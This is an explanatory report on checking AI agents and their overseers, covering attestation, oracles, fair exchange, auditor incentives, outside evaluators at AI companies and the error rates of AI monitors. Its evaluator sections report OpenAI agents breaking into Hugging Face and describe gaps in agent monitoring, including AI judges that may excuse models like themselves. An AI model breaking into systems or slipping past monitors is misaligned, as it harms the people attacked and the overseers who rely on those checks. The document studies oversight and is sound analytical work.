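Neither attestation nor proof would have prevented the fraud in which the agent paid the paper merchant's invoice into a fraudster's account. A valid chip report and proof of the model's output would have confirmed only that the right program processed the false bank details and produced the payment order.

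Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof leave three kinds of question open. One is whether the program is suitable. Asad and colleagues point out that a chip will sign the measurement of a program with a back door just as it would any other. Someone has to review the code, and no review can establish how a language model will behave on every input. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the same point about credentials for agents, which can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

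A proof of inference also doesn't establish whether the model's prompt was true. For an agent, that prompt includes whatever the harness reports about earlier steps. In the experiment where researchers changed a failing test result to a pass before the model saw it, a proof of the model's reply would still have been valid.

Finally, attestation does not establish whether the intended effect occurred. A model's output is only text until the harness carries it out. An attested gateway can show that it sent the order, but the firm still needs evidence from the bank, such as a signed receipt, to know that the money moved.

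### Outside facts in smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain. Many computers run it and compare results, so nobody has to trust a single operator's calculation. Those computers can't look up a fact on the internet, because they might get different answers and then disagree about the result. Instead, a source called an oracle has to submit the fact, and the contract accepts it as input. The question of why anyone should believe the oracle is called the oracle problem.

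Suppose a contract pays a farmer $50,000 if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June. Everyone can verify that the contract pays when the oracle reports 12 millimetres, but nothing on the blockchain shows how much rain fell. With attestation, an oracle running in a trusted execution environment could show that it fetched the figure from the national weather service over an encrypted connection and passed it on unchanged. The parties must still trust the weather service, which must in turn trust its rain gauge, and the farmer might have covered the gauge.

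Using several oracles protects against a few dishonest ones. If seven report and at most three lie, the middle figure always falls between the lowest and highest honest reports. But if all seven rely on the same weather station, a false reading there makes them all wrong. Some designs make each oracle pay a deposit and confiscate it if its figure is far from the others. This makes it expensive to lie alone, but it rewards agreement, so an honest oracle could lose its deposit if the others are wrong.

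A contract can produce a bad outcome even when the report it relies on is accurate. In October 2022, a trader drove up the price of a thinly traded token that Mango Markets, a blockchain lending and trading platform, accepted as collateral. The oracles correctly reported the inflated price, and the trader withdrew more than $100 million against it. This was possible because the contract's designers had used the latest market price as the measure of what the collateral was worth.

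The problem disappears only when the relevant fact is on the blockchain itself. A transfer of the blockchain's own currency is an entry in its ledger, so checking the ledger is enough to establish whether it happened. The problem is usually worse for AI agents than for the farmer's contract. The contract depends on one number that its authors could identify in advance, while an agent may act on hundreds of emails and web pages, any of which could be false.

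### Verifying agreements between states

The same techniques could let states check each other's compliance with an agreement about AI. Suppose two states agree on rules for training models in data centres, and each wants to check the other's computations without handing over its own code and data. Inspectors can visit, as they do under nuclear safeguards, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

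Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the initiative's main report on the subject, propose a scheme with three stages:

1. Hardware in each state's data centres produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and model weights in use. The commitments fix these without revealing them.
2. The state under inspection sends the actual material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre. Both states have built this centre together, and both inspect and guard it.
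3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the earlier commitments and run tests for compliance. Only the results leave the building.

One possible test is to repeat part of a declared training run and compare the result with the declared result. Running the test in the neutral centre makes it acceptable to a state with secrets, because neither side can see the material inside.

The commitments could come from the trusted execution features of existing AI chips, or from new devices that record all traffic on a data centre's network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the scheme. They estimate that designing, building and installing the network devices might take as little as several months of focused work, though the cost and difficulty at scale remain uncertain. Adding new features to AI chips would take several years.

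They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They say only "maybe" to whether states could, after those five years, verify agreements to detect and respond to emergencies in AI systems.

One obstacle is a weakness that also affects the firm's attested gateway, but here the adversary is far more capable. A state controls its own buildings and can spend heavily on defeating the hardware inside them. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides will inspect all the hardware and monitor it continuously. But nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The network devices have an advantage because they can use older manufacturing methods that both states could supervise. Monitoring will also produce ambiguous signals. AI chips often break down, so one that stops responding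 may have failed without any tampering.

A state could also train a model in an undeclared data centre. The verification hardware would produce no commitments from that site, just as a payment gateway has no record of a purchase made with a company card instead. Harack and colleagues rely on satellite images and intelligence to find such sites, but they assume developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres, which would be harder to spot. For AI in weapons and other mobile devices, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work, partly because states will not want rivals examining these devices.

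## Third parties as observers: their powers, incentives and independence

Two rival states might build a neutral data centre because neither can check the other without seeing its secrets. A third party can also solve a more basic problem called fair exchange, which requires that either both sides get what they were promised or neither gets anything. Two people who distrust each other cannot solve this problem just by exchanging messages.

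Suppose the firm and the paper merchant want to sign a supply contract online. Neither wants to sign first, because the other could keep the signed copy and look for a better offer. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that no fixed sequence of messages removes this risk:

1. Before the first message, neither side has the other's signature. After the last one, both do.
2. A message adds only to what its receiver knows. The sender learns nothing by sending it.
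3. One message must therefore be the first that gives either side the other's signature. Say it goes to the firm.
4. The merchant did not have the firm's signature before sending that message, and still doesn't. If the firm stops replying, it has a signed contract and the merchant has nothing.

Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999). If two parties could always end an exchange either both with the goods or both without, they could also agree on a common decision. Computer scientists had known since 1985 that no deterministic procedure guarantees such agreement when messages can be arbitrarily late and a participant may crash.

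Cryptographers can partly get around the result by having both sides release their secrets one bit at a time. If the merchant quits when it has 39 bits left to guess and the firm has 40, the firm needs at most twice as many guesses as the merchant. But this takes many messages, and the side with the faster computer has an advantage.

Receipts for automated actions have the same problem. In Figuera's protocol, the bank gets the payment order before it signs the receipt, so a dishonest bank could carry out the order and withhold the receipt.

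### Third parties that act only in a dispute

The simplest remedy is for both sides to send their signatures to a trusted intermediary, which forwards them once it has both. But the intermediary then handles every contract, and business stops whenever it is offline. N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner proposed an alternative in *Optimistic Protocols for Fair Exchange* (1997), in which the third party acts only if something goes wrong. A version for signatures, which Asokan and Waidner published with Victor Shoup in 1998, works roughly like this:

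1. The firm encrypts its signature so that only the third party can decrypt it. It sends the result to the merchant with a proof that a valid signature on the contract is inside.
2. The merchant checks the proof and sends its own signature.
3. The firm sends its signature unencrypted.

If the firm skips the last step, the merchant gives the third party its own signature and the firm's encrypted one. The third party decrypts the firm's signature for the merchant and passes the merchant's signature to the firm. If the merchant never replies in step 2, the firm can ask the third party to cancel, and the third party will then refuse to decrypt anything for that contract. The third party must eventually be reachable, and it must never both cancel and complete the same contract.

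Honest parties finish in three messages without contacting the third party. This protects their privacy and makes the service cheap, but the third party has no record of the exchanges that went smoothly. A firm that wants a witness to all 10,000 of its monthly payments needs a different arrangement.

The third party can repair only what it can replace or undo. It can replace a signature by decrypting a copy, and a bank can often reverse a card payment. But nobody can undo an email once the recipient has read it. In such cases, the third party can at most provide a signed statement of what each side did, which the injured side can take to court.

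### The third party as a security hole

In his 2001 essay *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on smart contracts, argued that a designer who writes a trusted third party into a protocol assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved. Somebody still has to build an organisation that deserves the trust, which usually costs far more than the rest of the protocol, and everyone who relies on that organisation is exposed if it fails. Szabo gave the certificate authority as one example.

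A Dutch certificate authority, DigiNotar, failed in the same way ten years later. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one that could be used to impersonate any Google site. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not tell the public. The Google certificate remained valid for almost six more weeks. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered it. More than 99% of those addresses were in Iran, where somebody was probably using the certificate to read private email. The intruder had deleted log entries, so Fox-IT could not be sure its list of false certificates was complete.

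A Gmail user in Iran raised the alarm. Google had built into its Chrome browser a list of the certificate authorities it used for its own sites, so Chrome rejected the DigiNotar certificate while other browsers accepted it. In effect, Google had given Chrome users a direct check for its own sites. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

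The impossibility proofs show that some tasks need a third party, but Szabo's objection is still a good reason to give that party as little power as possible and to make its mistakes visible to others. Optimistic protocols limit how often the third party acts, and Certificate Transparency's public logs let a bank discover a false certificate without waiting for the authority to report it.

### Paying a supervisor to report

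Even a competent third party may prefer not to report what it finds. The economist Jean Tirole models this problem with three roles in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal wants work done, an agent (here a person or company) does it, and a supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent and reports to the principal. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption about an audited party's log.

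Suppose a firm pays the software company that operates its payment agent a $10,000 bonus for every month in which an auditor reports no serious error. If the auditor finds one, the operator would pay up to $10,000 for the auditor not to report it. The firm can prevent this bribe by paying the auditor at least $10,000 for reporting the error. It can also cut the bonus to $4,000, which reduces the reward needed to $4,000 but gives the operator less reason to be careful. Tirole concluded that a principal who expects collusion will often choose weaker incentives of this kind. The risk of bribery may therefore leave an organisation with larger auditor rewards or a less careful operator, even if no bribery occurs.

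The side payment can be future work or access. An auditor who wants next year's contract, or an evaluator who wants to be given access again, has a reason to be lenient even if nobody proposes a deal.

Tirole's supervisor obtains evidence without effort, but real monitoring takes work, and a monitor can skip it. Suppose the firm divides the month's payments into 100 batches, and carefully checking one batch costs the auditor $20 in time. If the operator makes no errors because it expects checks, an auditor who writes "no errors" without looking is always right, and the firm cannot tell her from one who checked. Once the operator realises that nobody is checking, it has no reason to be careful.

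David Rahman's answer, in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), is for the principal to secretly arrange some deviations and pay the monitor for reporting them. The firm might arrange a wrong payment in 5% of batches, pay the auditor $500 for each one she finds, and charge her $50 for each error she reports in a clean batch. If a careful check always reveals the error, her choices look like this:

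| What the auditor does | Expected pay per batch | Cost of checking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | 0.05 × $500 = $25 | $20 | $5 |
| Reports "no errors" without checking | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reports an error every time without checking | 0.05 × $500 − 0.95 × $50 = −$22.50 | $0 | −$22.50 |

The auditor earns the most by checking honestly. The firm can plant fewer errors if the reward for finding them is larger. If it plants errors in 1% of batches, for example, the reward has to exceed $2,000. The firm can therefore get very close to error-free work, but it has to keep planting some errors, because otherwise the auditor would have nothing to find.

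Airports use a similar method. Software inserts pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them.

To make the scheme safer for itself, the firm should examine every error the auditor reports and pay her for genuine errors as well as planted ones. Otherwise the $50 charge would discourage her from reporting a mistake nobody planted. The firm should also plant the errors itself, because an operator who knew which batches contained them could sell the list to the auditor, who could then collect about $2,500 a month without checking anything. The firm could send the agent false invoices from a supplier it secretly controls, so that any money the agent pays comes back.

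### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial of a different system, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for the new rules:

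- Plants could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors chose numbers that would pass. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above it.

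Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

The plants also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The effect is modest, but it matters to anyone who relies on an intermediary because it shows that better reports changed what the plants did. The reduction depended on a regulator that could punish the worst offenders once it knew who they were.

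The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. Like Rahman's planted errors, the repeat measurements give the principal an independent answer to compare with the monitor's. But the engineers did not need to make any plant pollute more, because there was already plenty of pollution to detect.

### Wirecard's trustee

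An auditor can also fail by accepting another intermediary's word. The German payments company Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its balance sheet. In June 2020 it admitted that the money probably did not exist.

Wirecard's auditor was EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold there. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly managed the accounts. The money was later said to be at two banks in the Philippines, and when auditors finally checked with them, both replied that the documents were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after it announced that the money was missing. EY said it had been deceived by an elaborate fraud involving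 many parties.

Wirecard had arranged for the trustee to hold the accounts, so he was not independent evidence even though he was not an employee. The bank also knew more than he did about what he was reporting. Relying on him gave a fraudster another person to recruit without giving EY any new information about the money. The firm would make the same mistake if it accepted a payment agent's records because a consultant hired by the operator had confirmed them. It should ask the bank itself and have the reply sent directly to the firm.

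### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies run their most capable models internally before anyone outside can examine them. The public has to rely on the company, or on evaluators the company lets in, to learn how those models behave. The evaluators need access to the evidence, the competence to understand it, income that doesn't depend on their findings, and the freedom to publish them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, worked under very different terms in 2026, sometimes with the same company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement.

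From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test how it monitors its own agents. They published a summary on 22 October. From 29 July, two METR staff and one from Redwood also investigated the incident earlier that month in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They published the results in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

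| Engagement | What the evaluators could examine | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, four companies | Internal models with their unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used them | A report that no company had to approve, without the details that companies withheld |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its unedited reasoning and a version with fewer restrictions | A post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve |
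| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information |
| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, the agents' messages to one another, and nine OpenAI researchers | A full report, from which OpenAI could redact non-public information |

OpenAI had no right to approve the four-company report published in May, but the post on GPT-5.6 Sol a month later needed OpenAI's approval. The later engagements therefore did not simply build on the report's terms.

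### Who selects the evidence

The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring had escorts on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. AI companies worry that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. An evaluator can also lose secrets to a thief, as Szabo's argument would predict. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents at METR in 2026, though METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. Supervised devices are a reasonable precaution, but they may also let a company see which files interest the evaluator.

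Limits on the questions a third party investigates weaken its report. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the Hugging Face investigation. Six resembled questions from METR's earlier proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not show that OpenAI responded well.

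The evaluators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers as well. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that helped prepare the intrusion but did not take part in it. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the team already had. The time on site grew from the original two days to six.

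METR then tested the larger set for completeness. It took 100 random messages that agents had posted and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts lacked small parts of an agent's work. The test gives strong protection against an accidental gap but less against a deliberate one, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

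Access was also good in an earlier engagement at Anthropic. In a March post, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its agents, with substantial access to internal systems and staff who answered his questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access in METR's wider risk assessment allowed it to reach a conclusion about the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

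### Competence and time

METR and Redwood specialise in this work, so few outsiders were better qualified to investigate the Hugging Face incident. But the three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, when many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR called these agents "often-unreliable" and found errors that it had overlooked for some time. The team spot-checked the agents' work but had to defer to them to a substantial extent.

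The choice of reader also raises a question of independence, because OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol and some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. If the model tended to excuse conduct it might engage in itself, a spot check could miss the pattern. More time, or a second reading by another company's model, would have helped.

### Who pays, and what else an evaluator can lose

METR takes no fee from companies for such assessments, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate, for the Hugging Face investigation. Donors had committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so OpenAI could not threaten METR's survival by withholding the credits. But METR could not have analysed so much material in six days without them.

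Future access matters more than money, and METR is unusually open about this. In a footnote to the August report, it wrote that it had been conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, which affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. In the four-company report, METR admitted that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. A reader who commented on METR's summary of that report reasonably concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

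METR says in its defence that it stands by its substantive conclusions in both reports. Its worry about discouraging companies from granting access is also serious as long as access is voluntary. The supervisor in Tirole's model is similarly tempted not to report what he finds, but his principal can raise the reward for reporting. The public has no contract with METR, so readers cannot offset the value to METR of another invitation from OpenAI.

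In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work itself, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

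Gujarat's plants also paid auditors whom they had chosen, and the results were terrible. That does not show that Accenture will report falsely, since a large firm has a reputation to lose and the trial's auditors were producing routine measurements. But the trial's simplest remedy is available here too, and Anthropic has not adopted it for Accenture. Under that remedy, auditors are paid from a central fund and the audited company doesn't control who is assigned to it.

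### Redactions that readers cannot see

A redaction does the least damage when readers know about it. The August report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they at least know that METR was free to complain.

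The summary of the monitoring test offered less protection. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, so readers could not tell whether any removed detail was trivial or damaging. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

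OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR has not evaluated that claim and assessed the system only as it stood on and before 21 July. METR's work supports the claim that problems existed and its estimate of how much agent activity OpenAI could monitor, but the public has only OpenAI's word that the problems are fixed.

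The four-company report had a different weakness. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left, the published report could have looked the same. METR said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". No company could veto the text, however, and METR sent the companies a draft only as a courtesy, a week before its planned publication date.

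### The November agreements

After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that companies log serious misbehaviour by their agents. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them some of the same resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the agreements to the September White House accord, in which AI companies voluntarily accepted independent assessment.

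Apollo's terms are the clearest on publication. It will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

The agreement also covers what employees tell the evaluators. Apollo can publish this information only if it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. This is a sensible rule for hearsay, and it prevents OpenAI from secretly blocking a claim.

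The other agreements are narrower. Transluce gets six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so the public should probably regard it as a contractor. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed.

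The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall well short of the access OpenAI had promised. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain staff, and have short engagements. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when the chief executive had already promised much more. The three had been involved with the Hugging Face report and were dismissed after allegedly sharing information improperly with outside collaborators, so they have both inside knowledge and a grievance. The blogger also worries that the dismissals will discourage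 remaining staff from speaking openly to evaluators.

OpenAI replies that evaluators' access has to be balanced against security and confidentiality, and that the field has no standard terms yet. That may justify keeping evaluators out of the company chat, but it is a weaker defence of the choice of what to assess, because none of the four assessments is meant to establish whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

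## Error rates of monitors, including AI models that judge other AI models

Anyone who relies on a monitor needs to know how often it is wrong. It can pass a harmful action or flag a harmless one, and even a correct alarm achieves nothing if the person who receives it dismisses it. The share of harmful actions that a monitor and its reviewers catch is therefore:

share caught = coverage × (1 − miss rate) × share of alarms handled correctly

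Suppose an operator's agents take a million actions, of which 20 are harmful. The monitor covers 94% of actions, misses 17% of the harmful ones it covers and falsely flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. It therefore covers about 19 of the 20 harmful actions and flags about 16. It also flags about 3,760 harmless actions, so roughly one alarm in 240 is real. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the real alarms, they catch about 14 of the 20 harmful actions.

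Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces thousands of alarms when a monitor checks almost a million harmless actions. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 315 hours to check them all. If the monitor caught every harmful action, the share of alarms that are real would barely rise, to one in 200. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise that share more, to about one in 120.

The false-alarm rate doesn't appear in the formula, but it probably affects the share of alarms that people handle correctly. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how human reviewers at AI companies examine flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. After 200 false alarms in a row, a reviewer is likely to give the next alarm less attention.

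Coverage in the formula is the share of harmful actions that the monitor covers, but an operator usually knows only the share of all actions that it covers. The two are equal if harmful actions are spread evenly. If half of them fall in the 6% of actions that the monitor doesn't cover, it flags only about 8 of the 20 harmful actions.

### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the firm's agent gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong and a monitor misjudges 1 payment in 100. The agent and the monitor probably don't fail independently, so multiplying the two rates would not correctly show how often a payment is wrong and still gets through. If they did fail independently, it would happen in 1 payment in 100,000.

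Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why separately built systems tend to fail together. Some cases are harder than others, so a failure by one system suggests that the case is hard and that the other system is more likely to fail too.

For example, 2% of the firm's invoices might be hard to judge. The agent gets 5% of these wrong, the monitor misjudges 50% of them, and neither ever fails on an easy invoice. The overall error rates are still 1 in 1,000 for the agent and 1 in 100 for the monitor. But wrong payments get through 5 times in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5), which is 50 times the product of the two overall rates. This happens even if the agent and the monitor fail independently on any particular hard invoice.

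The miss rate used to calculate the share caught avoids this problem because it covers only harmful actions. In this example it is 50%, since every wrong payment involves a hard invoice. An operator should therefore measure the miss rate on harmful actions that its own agent takes, because the rate for invented attacks or another agent's mistakes may be very different.

### A backup that may be perfect

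Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplication is justified. One of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The target was for it to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults at all.

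Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that would eventually make it fail. Then:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. A perfect backup never fails, so both systems can fail together only if the backup is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the complex system does.
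3. The backup either contains a fault or doesn't, whichever demand comes next. If the two probabilities are known, learning that the backup has a fault does not change the chance that the complex system will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the probability that both fail is at most 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The firm got the same figure by multiplying two failure rates, but here 0.01 is the probability that the backup has any relevant fault. Justifying that number is much harder than showing that the backup fails on 1% of demands. Assessors would want a proof that the program meets its specification and strong evidence that the specification is right.

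Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose one team built both systems and may have misunderstood what they were for. If the team understood, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If it didn't, they are 0.0018 and 0.018. If both cases are equally likely, the averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is about 0.000016, which is 1.6 times the product of the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, for backups that are close enough to perfect for practical purposes.

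A shared input can also make both systems fail. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled faulty sensor readings. They point out that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. Similarly, if an agent and a payment gateway both take a supplier's bank details from the same forged email, both will accept the fraudster's account.

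The bound suits a gateway that refuses orders above $10,000 and the simple controller that Simplex keeps in reserve, because programs that simple could be perfect. But an AI monitor with known misses is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound equals the agent's own failure rate. The monitor may still be useful, but the operator has to measure its miss rate to find out how useful.

### Programs and models that fail together

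Programs written separately from the same specification can fail together far more often than independence would predict. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), which tested engineers' hope that separate teams would produce programs with unrelated faults. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Most of the programs were very reliable, but more than one failed on 1,255 of a million random inputs. Littlewood and Rushby note that the experiments also found considerable benefits from diversity on average. A second program helps, but the two programs' failure rates are not enough to calculate by how much.

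Language models have more reasons than those students to make the same mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text and often use similar designs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Their data covered 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 that rated job applicants' résumés. On one leaderboard, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

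Models from the same company tended to agree more, but choosing models from different companies did not guarantee independent errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If an operator replaces both its agent and its monitor with more accurate models, the two may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

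Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two good models will agree often just by being right. In simplified form, the measure is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 when both are wrong). If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' full version of κ uses the probability each model assigns to each option instead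 of its final choice.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" reports that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for how capable the judged models were. It also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A model used to monitor another may therefore rate it too highly if the two are similar, and may miss mistakes that it would make itself.

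### Panels of models

A majority vote among several models can still be wrong, because the models can choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult test. On 160 questions, every model was wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% of the models would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied by question from about 23% to 100%, with no obvious concentration in between.

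A newer test suggests that models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions. Weak models on the panel may explain part of the shortfall, but correlated errors are more likely the main cause, given how often the models agreed on wrong answers.

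For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. That is little use in an exam, because nobody knows in advance which model to believe. A panel of monitors, however, can block an action if any of them flags it. This would catch more harmful actions than a majority vote but would also produce more false alarms. If 15 monitors each had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and their false alarms were independent, at least one would flag about 5.8% of harmless actions. In the million-action example, that is roughly 55,000 false alarms instead of 3,760.

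These studies mostly measured answers to exam questions, so their figures should not be used to estimate how often an agent and its monitor fail together. They do show that a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests.

### Claude Code's auto mode

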